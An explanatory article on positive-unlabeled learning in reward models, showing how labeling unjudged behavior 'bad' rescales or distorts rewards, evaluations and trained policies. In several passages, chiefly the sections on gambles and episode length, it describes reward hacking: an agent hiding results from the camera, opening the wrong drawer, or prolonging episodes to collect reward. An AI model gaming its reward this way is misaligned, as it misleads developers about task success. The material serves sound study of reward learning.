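# When treating unlabeled behavior as bad corrupts learned reward models

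## Good, bad and unlabeled behavior in reward learning

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behavior of an artificial agent, such as a robot or a language model, so that training can push the agent toward high-scoring behavior. Developers often build one from examples they know to be good and a much larger pool of behavior that nobody has judged. The easiest way to train a classifier on this data is to label the whole pool "bad", even though some of it is good. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning deals with data that combines known positive examples with examples whose class is unknown. Its results show when labeling the whole pool "bad" only rescales the reward and when it causes the model to rank worse behavior above better behavior.

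A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Running the policy for a while produces a trajectory, the record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. For a robot arm that might be thirty seconds of video and motor commands; for a language model it is a prompt and the response. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, which Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write as

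V^π = E^π [ Σ γ^t r_t ], summed over all steps t ≥ 0.

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less.

In a simulator, a program can compute the reward by checking, for example, whether a cup is on a shelf. On a real robot, either a person scores every attempt or an engineer tunes a formula by trial and error, and a learned reward model is meant to replace both. For language models, the standard method goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers train the reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then use its scores to adjust the language model. Errors in the scores carry over to the policy. On three simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out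 attempts and the performance of the policy they trained with it.

### Many successes, few verified failures

People collect good examples on purpose. Someone who wants a robot to copy demonstrations has little use for failed ones, so the large robot datasets consist mostly of successes. The best-known of these, Open X-Embodiment, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Success examples can also come from people who could not do the task. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) points out that a user can show what an open door looks like without knowing how the robot should open it, or can find pictures of the finished job online.

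Verified failures take more work to collect, because someone has to let the robot fail, watch the attempt and judge it a failure. A few failures are not enough, because a task can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right. During training, a policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier can mistake them for successes. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), preventing this requires negative examples that cover the entire state space, unless the user keeps answering questions during training.

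Researchers have started to build datasets that include robot failures. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, mentions RoboMIND, which has about 5,000 real failures and their causes. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) is much bigger, with 124,354 trajectories that capture failures across 85 manipulation tasks. Other groups create failure examples from successful attempts. Lee and colleagues pair the video of a success with an instruction it does not satisfy, or cut the video off before the end, which gave them 54,135 extra examples. Liang and colleagues doubt that such methods are enough, since each produces only its own kind of failure. For instance, a video played backward looks like lost progress, but it does not show what happens when a robot drops a cup.

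### Where unjudged behavior gets the label "bad"

In imitation learning, the reward often comes from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from the agent's own behavior. All of the agent's behavior is labeled negative. Xu and Denil (2019) argue in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that this labeling is reasonable only at the start of training, while the agent acts more or less at random. Once the agent has learned something, its behavior includes both successes and failures.

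Success classifiers have the same problem. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained one to recognize whether an arrangement of blocks satisfies an instruction such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The positive examples came from a fixed set of finished arrangements, and the negative examples were states the policy had reached. As the policy improved, more of these negatives satisfied the instruction.

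In offline reinforcement learning, developers train a policy from recorded data without further interaction. Reward labels are expensive and recordings are cheap, so Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, simply gave every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward, zero. (It often worked, for reasons that take some explaining.)

For language models, unlabeled behavior includes users' silence. A person who copies an answer probably liked it, but a satisfied person may also read the answer and copy nothing, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. A model's own sampled answers raise a similar problem when there is only one reference answer to compare them with. The low-scoring samples may include other correct responses, so *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement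 Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) treats the samples as unlabeled.

### Notation and a running example

Most of the notation below comes from *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020), the standard survey of the field. Let x be the reward model's input for one piece of behavior, which may be a whole trajectory, a single state, or a prompt with its response. The true class y is 1 if the behavior is good and 0 if it is bad. The label indicator s is 1 if the behavior is labeled good and 0 if it is unlabeled. Only good behavior gets labeled, so y must be 1 when s = 1 but can be 0 or 1 when s = 0.

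Suppose a robot tries to put a cup on a shelf in 1,000 trajectories and succeeds in 400 of them. A technician labels 100 of the successes as good. The other 900 trajectories have no label, so the data doesn't show that 300 of them are also successes.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| q(x) | success probability | probability that behavior with features x is good | averages 0.4 over all trajectories |
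| α | class prior | share of good behavior in the population the reward model must judge | 400/1,000 = 0.4 |
| c | label frequency | share of all good examples that received a label | 100/400 = 0.25 |
| e(x) | propensity | probability that a good example with features x received a label | averages 0.25 over the good trajectories |

The success probability q(x) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the observation may not show whether the robot succeeded. Suppose the robot's arm hides the cup at the end of ten trajectories that otherwise look alike, and seven of the ten succeeded. Then q(x) = 0.7 for all ten. Ambiguous observations are common in practice. When Liang and colleagues reviewed 1,117 videos of real robots, over a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence about the task.

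If the technician chose the 100 labeled successes at random, every good trajectory had the same chance of being labeled, and e(x) = c = 0.25 everywhere. Most PU methods assume this, and the assumption is called "selected completely at random" (SCAR). Selection bias occurs when it fails. If half of the 400 successes were quick and half slow, and the technician labeled 90 quick ones and 10 slow ones, the propensity would be 0.45 for quick successes and 0.05 for slow ones, although c would still be 0.25. With or without selection bias, a trajectory with features x is labeled with probability e(x)q(x), because it has to be good and then be picked.

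A pseudo-negative is an example labeled "bad" without anyone having judged it. Labeling the technician's unjudged trajectories "bad" creates 900 pseudo-negatives. Of these, 600 are labeled correctly and 300 are false negatives, meaning good trajectories labeled "bad".

### One sample or two

The technician worked with one-sample data, where someone chooses which examples to label from a single pool. Logs of user activity have this form. In two-sample data, the positives come from a separate source, and the unlabeled examples are a sample of the whole population. Xu and Denil use two-sample data for imitation, with demonstrations from an expert and unlabeled examples from the agent.

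The difference changes the number of false negatives. For one-sample data, Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk (2023), in *Single-sample Versus Case-control Sampling Scheme for Positive Unlabeled Data*, give the share of good behavior among the unlabeled as

α(1 − c) / (1 − αc),

which is 0.3/0.9, or one third, in the example. Suppose instead that the technician leaves the 1,000 trajectories alone and records 100 fresh successes. All 400 good trajectories stay in the pool, and the share of false negatives is α itself, 40 percent. The label frequency changes as well, to 100/500 = 0.2, because there are now 500 good examples in the combined data.

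The gap between one third and 40 percent is small, but it grows with the number of labels. If the technician labels 360 of the 400 successes in the single pool, only 40 of the 640 unlabeled trajectories are good, about 6 percent. If the 360 labeled successes come from a separate recording session, 40 percent of the unlabeled trajectories are still good. Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk complain that researchers often apply a method designed for two-sample data to a single pool, sometimes right after stating which scheme they assume. In their experiments, this mistake mattered most when at least half of the positives had labels.

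The two schemes also differ in what remains unknown. In a single pool, we can measure the labeled share, which equals αc, or 0.1 in the example. That share is equally consistent with α = 0.4 and c = 0.25 or with α = 0.1 and c = 1, in which case every pseudo-negative really is bad. With two samples, the number of positives depends only on how long someone kept recording.

Success examples on their own do not determine q(x) either. By Bayes' rule,

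q(x) = α · f₊(x) / f(x),

where f₊(x) is how common x is among successes and f(x) is how common it is in all behavior. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with a user who completes a task by two strategies. If one strategy turns up more often among the successes, it may work better, or the user may just have tried it more. To tell which, one has to know how often the user attempted each, and this is normally not recorded. Earlier methods, they observe, took the agent's own data as a stand-in for the user's without stating the assumption.

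### Verified failures, label noise and one-class learning

A verified failure is one that someone has judged to be a failure, while the only evidence for a pseudo-negative is its missing label. The manufactured failures of Lee and colleagues fall in between. Nobody checked each one in the training data, but a video of a robot opening a drawer is very likely a failure at "close the drawer", and people did verify the examples in the test set. In their survey, Bekker and Davis call the assumption that everything unlabeled is negative the simplest and most naive in the field. They mention it for completeness and then ignore it, but practitioners often make this assumption anyway because it lets them run any standard classifier.

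False negatives differ from ordinary label noise, which large datasets often tolerate, because they affect only good examples. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) defines the textbook version, symmetric noise, as each label flipping independently with the same probability ρ, below one half. With ρ = 0.3, about 300 of the 1,000 trajectories would have wrong labels, as many as in the running example, but about 120 would be good trajectories labeled "bad" and 180 would be bad ones labeled "good". With pseudo-negatives, all 300 errors are good trajectories labeled "bad". Three quarters of the good trajectories therefore have the wrong label, a higher rate than symmetric noise allows, and none of the bad ones do. Bekker and Davis call this one-sided label noise, with flip rates of 1 − c for good examples and 0 for bad ones under SCAR.

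One-class learning avoids false negatives by using no pool. An engineer who monitors helicopter gearboxes may have plenty of readings from healthy machines and none from broken ones, and can fit a boundary around the healthy readings. PU learning keeps the pool, which provides information that the 100 labeled successes can't provide alone. Under SCAR, a region with many unlabeled trajectories and few labeled ones is probably a region of bad behavior. Discarding the pool would lose that information. The damage comes from developers labeling the pool as bad, which *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes as a systematic bias against the positives in the pool.

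### What "good" means

Whether a pseudo-negative is false depends on what y stands for. If a robot puts a cup on the shelf with a grip the expert never uses, labeling the attempt bad is an error when good means task success, but correct when good means resemblance to the expert. Discriminators in imitation learning reward resemblance, but Xu and Denil treat the demonstrations as examples of success, arguing that in most imitation problems people want the task done. Their case for calling the agent's behavior unlabeled depends on that interpretation.

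Wang and colleagues treat the user's preference as the hidden class, and in their model a copy happens only if the user both likes the answer and acts on it. Preference can still mean several things. They tested their method on three public datasets with known ratings, using helpfulness as the measure of preference in one, an overall score in another and severity of harm in the third.

Task success can also be ambiguous. A robot may put the cup on the shelf and then knock it off. Liang and colleagues scored their recordings both by the actions completed and by the state of the task, and the two final scores differed in over a third of the executions. Bahdanau and colleagues had to decide whether a block in the top corner of a grid is "above" one in the opposite bottom corner. They chose to require immediate adjacency, a choice they described as arbitrary.

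Such decisions change the figures in the running example. Suppose the cup must also end up upright, and that all 100 labeled successes pass this test but 80 of the 300 unlabeled ones do not. With the same trajectories and labels, α falls from 0.4 to 0.32, c rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, and 220 of the 900 pseudo-negatives are false instead of 300.

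## What a reward model learns when unlabeled counts as bad

A classifier trained to treat every unlabeled trajectory as bad estimates how likely a trajectory is to be labeled, not how likely it is to be good. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) call a classifier traditional if it separates good examples from bad ones, and nontraditional if it separates labeled examples from unlabeled ones. Without verified failures, a developer can train only the nontraditional kind directly. Elkan and Noto showed that under SCAR, the nontraditional classifier's output is the traditional classifier's output multiplied by a constant.

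### Labels picked from a single pool

Take all the trajectories that share the features x, and suppose that a fraction p of them have labels. If the classifier gives them all the score g, the standard log loss averages

−p log g − (1 − p) log(1 − g),

which is smallest at g = p. With enough data, the score therefore approaches P(s = 1 | x), the probability that a trajectory with features x has a label. That probability is q(x)e(x), the chance of being good times the chance of then being picked. Under SCAR e(x) equals c everywhere, so the score is c·q(x).

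In the running example, c = 0.25. A trajectory that is certainly a success scores 0.25, because three out of four such trajectories have no label. The trajectories in which the arm hides the cup have q(x) = 0.7 and score 0.175, and certain failures score 0. The ranking is right, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects all 1,000 trajectories. A threshold of 0.5c, or 0.125, accepts the trajectories that are more likely good than bad. Dividing every score by c recovers q(x). Both corrections require knowing c, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

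This is the harmless case for a reward model, because a reward of c·q(x) is the correct reward scaled down by a constant factor.

The missing label is also weak evidence that a trajectory is bad. Elkan and Noto show that an unlabeled trajectory with features x is good with probability (1 − c)q(x) / (1 − c·q(x)). For an unlabeled trajectory with a hidden cup, that is about 0.64 instead of 0.7. Their second training method enters each unlabeled example twice, as good with this probability as its weight and as bad with the remaining weight.

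### Positives collected separately

With two-sample data, developers often give the positives and the unlabeled pool equal total weight in the loss, whatever their sizes. The best score for features x is then the positives' share of the combined density,

D(x) = f₊(x) / (f₊(x) + f(x)).

Bayes' rule gives f₊(x) = q(x)f(x)/α. Substituting this and canceling f(x) leaves

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + α).

*Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) derives a more general formula that also allows for bad examples among the positives. When all the positives are good and the weights are equal, it reduces to q(x) = α·D(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is the same relation solved for q(x).

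| Success probability q(x) | D(x) if α = 0.1 | D(x) if α = 0.4 | D(x) if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Every column rises with q(x), so the ranking is right here too. A score of 0.5 means that q(x) = α, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts whatever is better than the pool's average. It accepts trajectories with just over a 10 percent chance of success when a tenth of the pool is good, and rejects trajectories with a 70 percent chance when 80 percent of the pool is good. A cutoff at q(x) = 0.5 requires a threshold of 0.5/(0.5 + α), which is 0.83, 0.56 and 0.38 for the three pools. Bekker and Davis describe the same shift for a single pool when a developer reweights the labeled and unlabeled examples to balance them. They add that the shift does no harm if the classes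 don't overlap or are equally common.

The two-sample score D(x) is also nonlinear in q(x). With α = 0.4, raising q(x) from 0.4 to 0.7 adds 0.14 to the score, while raising it from 0.7 to 1 adds only 0.08. Unlike c·q(x), D(x) is therefore not a scaled-down version of the correct reward, and using it can change which policy earns the most. The ratio D(x)/(1 − D(x)) equals q(x)/α, so a developer can use it to recover the correct reward up to a constant factor without knowing α.

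How much the curve bends depends on how the examples are weighted. If each example counts once, with n₊ positives and n unlabeled examples, the formula becomes q(x)/(q(x) + αn/n₊). For 100 fresh successes and the pool of 1,000 trajectories, αn/n₊ is 4. A trajectory that is certain to be a success (q(x) = 1) then scores only 0.2, and the curve is almost a straight line.

### What survives and what is lost

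Under both schemes, the score rises with the success probability q(x), so ranking trajectories by either gives the same order. Measures that depend only on the order are also unaffected. The most common is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good example scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half.

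Elkan and Noto tested this on protein records. They used 2,453 records from a specialized database as labeled positives and 4,906 from a general database as unlabeled data. An earlier manual search had shown that 348 of the unlabeled records also belonged in the specialized database. They trained a classifier with all 4,906 labeled negative, then rescaled its scores. It reached an AUC of 0.9895, compared with 0.9912 when trained on the true labels. This was an easy test, since only 7 percent of the unlabeled records were false negatives and almost 88 percent of all the positives had labels.

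Without verified failures, a developer can only measure how often a labeled example outranks an unlabeled one. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, relate this figure to the true AUC for two-sample data:

measured AUC = α/2 + (1 − α) · true AUC.

A fraction α of the unlabeled examples are good, and a labeled success outranks those only half the time. With α = 0.4, a perfect reward model has a measured AUC of 0.8, and one with a true AUC of 0.9 has a measured AUC of 0.74. The measured AUC is too low for any model that ranks better than chance, but it still puts models in the right order. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the order is also right for single pools, and that developers can use it without knowing α.

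When unlabeled counts as bad, accuracy measured against the labels can favor the worse reward model. Suppose a reward model accepts 90 percent of the good trajectories in the running example, labeled or not, and 20 percent of the bad ones. It classifies 840 of the 1,000 correctly but agrees with the labels on only 600. A model that rejects everything classifies 600 correctly and agrees with the labels on 900, so a developer who trusted the labels would choose it even though it is useless. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) warns of this mistake in evaluations that count every unlabeled example as negative.

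Balanced error, the average of the error rates on good and bad examples, is an exception among measures that need a threshold. Let γ be the fraction of good examples a model accepts and η the fraction of bad ones. The true balanced error is

½[1 − (γ − η)].

With a two-sample pool standing in for the bad examples, the acceptance rate η becomes αγ + (1 − α)η, and the measured balanced error is

½[1 − (1 − α)(γ − η)].

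Both are smallest when γ − η is largest, so the same threshold minimizes both. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) extends this result and the AUC result to other kinds of label corruption. According to *Fast Nonparametric Estimation of Class Proportions in the Positive-Unlabeled Classification Setting* (Zeiberg, Jain and Radivojac, 2020), developers need the class prior to choose a threshold that minimizes the ordinary error rate or maximizes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

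Scores from different pools are not comparable either. In the table, a trajectory with a 40 percent chance of success scores 0.80 when α = 0.1, while a certain success scores 0.71 when α = 0.4. If the first pool comes from a hard task and the second from an easier one, separate reward models trained on them will score a likely failure at the hard task above a certain success at the easier one. Retraining on an improving agent's behavior also shifts the scores. As α rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the score of a certain success drops from 0.91 to 0.56.

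The problem also arises with single pools. If a technician labels 100 of the 1,000 trajectories in each of two pools, the label frequency c is 1 in a pool with α = 0.1 but only 0.125 in a pool with α = 0.8. A trajectory that is certain to be a success then scores 1 in the first pool and 0.125 in the second. Merging the pools doesn't help, because the label frequency then depends on the task, which violates SCAR.

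### The case for labeling the pool "bad"

A developer who only needs a ranking can argue that none of these losses matter and that labeling the whole pool "bad" is good enough. Jain and his coauthors note that this strategy gives an optimal classifier "under mild conditions". For a reward model, the argument needs four premises:

1. Every good trajectory was equally likely to get a label (SCAR).
2. The data are unlimited.
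3. The model is flexible enough to represent c·q(x) or D(x).
4. Training finds that function instead of fitting the individual labels.

If all four hold, the ranking is exactly right, and the developer needs neither α nor c.

SCAR is an assumption about the people or systems that assign the labels. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) say in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that it often fails in practice. When it fails, the score is e(x)q(x), which can rank a bad trajectory above a good one that people seldom label.

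Limited data makes the ranking noisier, and missing labels add to the noise. For example, a single pool might contain two groups of 40 trajectories, one with q(x) = 1 and the other with q(x) = 0.7. If someone judged every trajectory, the groups would have 40 and about 28 successes, and the ranking would almost never be wrong. If only a quarter of the successes are labeled, the expected numbers of labels are 10 and 7, and chance reverses the order roughly one time in six. More data fixes this, but the developer needs much more of it than with complete labels.

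A model can be flexible enough to separate good points from bad ones but too rigid to separate labeled points from unlabeled ones. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu et al., 2021) gives a two-dimensional example. The good points fill a triangle above the horizontal axis, and the bad points fill one below it that stretches to the right. Half the unlabeled points are good and half are bad. A horizontal line separates good from bad perfectly, but the best linear fit to labeled versus unlabeled points was a tilted line, which ranked some points in the wrong order. The error would remain with unlimited data. Half the unlabeled points lie in the same triangle as the labeled ones, so no line can separate the two groups, and the classifier reduces its loss by also using a point's horizontal position.

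Such a mismatch can also be harmless. Elkan and Noto simulated 500 good and 1,000 bad points, labeled a fifth of the good ones, and used a model that could not represent the true probabilities exactly. After rescaling, the model's boundary differed visibly from the one learned with full labels, but the two agreed closely wherever both classes were common. Large neural networks are flexible enough that they rarely violate this premise, but the same flexibility makes the fourth premise less likely to hold.

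### When the network memorizes its labels

The derivation of c·q(x) started from many trajectories with the same features x, of which a fraction p had labels. But no two thirty-second videos are identical. If a network can tell every video apart, each group contains a single trajectory, p is either 1 or 0, and the loss is smallest when labeled trajectories score 1 and unlabeled ones score 0. Scores settle near c·q(x) only if something makes the network score similar trajectories alike, such as limited size, regularization (a penalty on complex solutions) or a short training run. *Positive-unlabeled convolutional neural networks for particle picking in cryo-electron micrographs* (2018) identifies the same flaw in the naive objective, which is smallest when the classifier perfectly separates the labeled positives from the unlabeled data. The paper adds that it can still be effective when the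 pool contains few positives.

In the running example, a network that memorized every label would give 1 to the 100 labeled successes and 0 to everything else, so the 300 unlabeled successes would tie with the 600 failures. Its AUC against the true classes would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 on all 1,000 trajectories, although a perfect ranking was possible if q(x) was always 0 or 1. On the 900 unlabeled trajectories alone, its ranking would be no better than chance. A developer can sometimes detect memorization from the scores. Under SCAR, no correct score in a single pool exceeds c, so scores near 1 on the labeled examples indicate memorization unless nearly every good example has a label.

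According to *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2019), deep networks fit the true negatives first and memorize the hidden positives as negatives later. The researchers computed each unlabeled example's loss at various points in training, treating the example as negative. Early on, a high loss was a good sign of a hidden positive. After 200 passes through the data, the high-loss group contained more true negatives.

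Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Myopia*, measured how much treating unlabeled examples as negative can reduce accuracy. They trained image classifiers this way on batches with equal numbers of labeled and unlabeled examples. When they used the true labels to choose when to stop training, this simple method beat a leading positive-unlabeled (PU) learning method on three of four image tasks, but accuracy soon fell as training continued. On the task where 60 percent of the images were positive, accuracy on the unlabeled images was 85.5 percent at the best stopping point and 72.9 percent at the point they chose using a validation set of positives only.

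Garg and his coauthors also found that the naive classifier got worse with longer training. They compared it with a method designed to resist memorization, which in each round sets aside the highest-scoring fraction α of the pool and treats only the rest as negative. On a two-class version of the image dataset CIFAR-10, this method reached 82.3 percent accuracy, against 76.9 percent for the naive classifier, even though the researchers gave both methods the true α and used true labels to stop the naive one at its best. On movie reviews the gap was much smaller, 87.4 percent against 86.1.

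These experiments used image and text classifiers, not reward models, but the same risk applies to discriminators in imitation learning because demonstration sets are usually small. The risk is greatest when a developer uses the reward model to score the pool it was trained on, because the network may have memorized the label "bad" for each of those trajectories. Jain and his coauthors avoided this by training 100 small networks on different samples of the data and scoring each example only with networks that had not been trained on it.

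Stopping early can also preserve the ranking, but a developer without verified failures has to decide when to stop. Garg and his coauthors tried stopping once the loss on held-out positive and unlabeled data no longer fell, and found that this ended training far too soon. AUC on held-out data is a better guide in theory, because it orders models correctly without requiring α. But this holds only on average, and a developer who holds back 20 of 100 labels will get a noisy measurement.

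## When a correct ranking of states still gives the wrong policy

A reward model can rank every state correctly and still train an agent to take the worse of two options. Training maximizes expected total reward, which is the sum of the scores over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), averaged over the outcomes that might follow an action. Sums and averages depend on how far apart the scores are, which a ranking doesn't specify. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that ordinal information alone is insufficient when outcomes depend on chance.

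### Why rescaling does no harm

When labels are picked from a single pool under SCAR, the score is c·q(x). If c multiplies every reward r_t in the expected total V^π, it factors out of the sum and the average, so each policy's total becomes c·V^π and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds that this holds however the environment responds to the agent's actions. With c = 0.25, a robot that succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts averages a reward of 0.15 per attempt and one that succeeds in 50 percent averages 0.125, so the better robot still earns more.

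The scale matters once the objective contains another term. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.3 from the robot's reward for each attempt, to limit wear on its motors. An attempt that is certain to succeed is then worth 0.7 under the true reward but −0.05 under the rescaled one, so the robot does best by never trying. Language models have a similar problem because developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Multiplying the reward by 0.25 has the same effect as making that penalty four times as large. A developer can retune the penalty without knowing c.

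### A gamble the agent wrongly refuses

With two-sample data and equal weights, the score is D = q/(q + α). Suppose α = 0.5 and the robot can shelve the cup in two ways. If it reaches around the side, its arm always hides the cup at the end, and half of these trajectories succeed, so q = 0.5 every time. If it lifts the cup in full view, the cup lands on the shelf 60 percent of the time (q = 1) and falls the other 40 percent (q = 0).

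| Reward | Hidden placement | Open lift | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| q (true success probability) | 0.50 | 0.60 | open lift |
| D | 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.40 | hidden placement |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 0.6 × 1.10 = 0.66 | hidden placement |
| D/(1 − D) | 1.00 | 0.6 × 2.00 = 1.20 | open lift |

Both D and −log(1 − D), a common reward in imitation learning, rank the three possible endings correctly. But raising q from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.50 to D, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.17. With D as the reward, the robot therefore gains little from a certain success compared with what it loses from a certain failure. The reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + q/α), which is less curved than D but still not linear in q. The ratio D/(1 − D) equals q/α, which is linear in q, so it gives the right choice.

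The true break-even point is a 50 percent success rate for the lift. An agent trained on D prefers the lift only if it works more than 75 percent of the time, and an agent trained on −log(1 − D) only if it works more than 63 percent of the time. These thresholds rise to 92 and 75 percent when α = 0.1, and fall to 68 and 59 percent when α = 0.9. The distortion is therefore worst when the pool contains few successes, even though few of the pseudo-negatives are then false. The break-even point also depends on how the examples are weighted. With 100 fresh successes, a pool of 1,000 trajectories with α = 0.4, and equal weight for every example, the break-even point for D is 56 percent, and the agent would choose the lift.

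The curve also rewards the robot for hiding its results, which it could do by moving its arm in front of the camera. If the open lift worked only half the time, the two methods would be equally good, but the lift would average 0.33 and the hidden placement would still score 0.50.

Such reversals are hard to rule out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total under one and lowers it under the other. One of its theorems, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), covers sets of policies that include all small variations of some policy. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them rates every policy the same. A curved score that misorders even one pair of policies in the set can therefore be hacked. The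 theorem doesn't apply if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, so an imperfect score may be safe in that case.

Real training usually stops well before the best policy, and the curve can do damage before then. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robots fine-tuned on learned visual rewards and found that an outcome becomes more common when it scores above the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores below success. In a task where the robot had to open the middle drawer, training on the reward model Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Robometer's AUC for telling successes from failures was 0.85 before training. It scored opening the wrong drawer as progress. Missing labels didn't cause that error, but the same rule applies to D.

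In an example pool with α = 0.5, 42 percent of trajectories are certain successes, 38 percent are certain failures, and the remaining 20 percent are ambiguous, succeeding with probability q = 0.4. Because the ambiguous trajectories succeed less often than the average of 0.5, light training on the true reward would make them rarer. But they score 0.44 on D, above the pool average of 0.37, so light training on D makes them more common if any trajectory can replace any other.

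### When success is visible

The reversal disappears if every state that earns reward clearly shows success or failure. Then q is always 0 or 1, and D takes only two values, 0 and 1/(1 + α). Two points always lie on a straight line, so D = q/(1 + α), which is the correct reward on a smaller scale. The same argument covers any score f that increases with q and has finite values at both ends:

f(q) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] · q.

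The bracket is a positive scaling factor and does no harm. The term f(0) is a constant that the agent receives at every scored step, whatever it does. If all episodes have the same number of scored steps, this constant adds the same amount to every policy's total and doesn't change how the policies rank.

Robots often don't meet this condition because a single camera view may not show the outcome. Scoring every step also reintroduces intermediate values of q, since a half-finished attempt has an uncertain outcome even on perfect video. Scoring only the final state avoids this second problem.

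### Rewards that depend on episode length

When episodes can differ in length, the constant no longer cancels. Adding b to the reward at each of T steps adds b·T to the total (ignoring discounting), so a positive b rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, and a negative b for ending it sooner.

The usual rewards in adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator D supplies the reward, have this kind of bias built in. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so an extra step never lowers the total reward. The reward log D is never positive, and with α = 0.5 the agent receives −0.41 per step even when success is certain. A third version, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign. In terms of the success probability q, it equals log q − log α, so the class prior α adds the same constant, −log α, to the reward at every step. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.8 as the agent improves, the reward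 for every state drops by 2.08. The reward for a state with q = 0.4 then falls from 1.39 per step to −0.69.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of the positive bias. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The discriminator ranks the backward step last, but the agent still gains by taking it because doing so lets it collect the reward for the forward step twice.

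Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested both biases in five grid worlds. With −log(1 − D), agents succeeded 3 percent of the time in an empty room and never in the other four worlds, and episodes ran to the time limit. With log D, agents always succeeded in the two worlds where an episode could end only at the goal. But the researchers also replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5, which gives a penalty of log 0.5 at every step and no information about the expert. Agents in the empty room still succeeded every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalty. In a world with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode, agents given the constant penalty went to the nearest door, which was the right one a quarter of the time.

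A constant positive reward can look just as much like learning. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. With the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations.

### What the bias did to published comparisons

A bias like this can make one reward formula look better at imitation than another. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks while varying dozens of design choices. In five of the tasks, an episode ended early if the robot fell over or dropped a pen, so longer episodes went with better behavior. On these tasks −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst, which is the order expected from the bias. Orsini and colleagues concluded that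 much of the learning came from the bias rather than from imitation.

They then repeated the comparison with absorbing states, the remedy that Kostrikov and colleagues had proposed, and the advantage of −log(1 − D) disappeared. Standard code gives the agent zero reward after an episode ends. With an absorbing state, the agent instead moves to a dummy state and stays there forever, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. A constant b in the reward then applies at every step, before and after the ending, and adds b/(1 − γ) to the total of every policy. The agent can therefore no longer avoid a penalty by ending early or collect a bonus by staying longer. The discriminator can also learn from the demonstrations whether the expert tends to finish.

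This evidence is strong for the tasks Orsini and colleagues used, because they varied the reward formula and the absorbing state separately across many configurations. Absorbing states work less well when episodes can end in several ways. A single absorbing state follows both the right door and the wrong one, so the reward it gives is the same in both cases. In the four-door world, Jena and colleagues measured a success rate of 26 percent with their version of discriminator-actor-critic, compared with 93 percent for log D and 97 percent for log D − log(1 − D).

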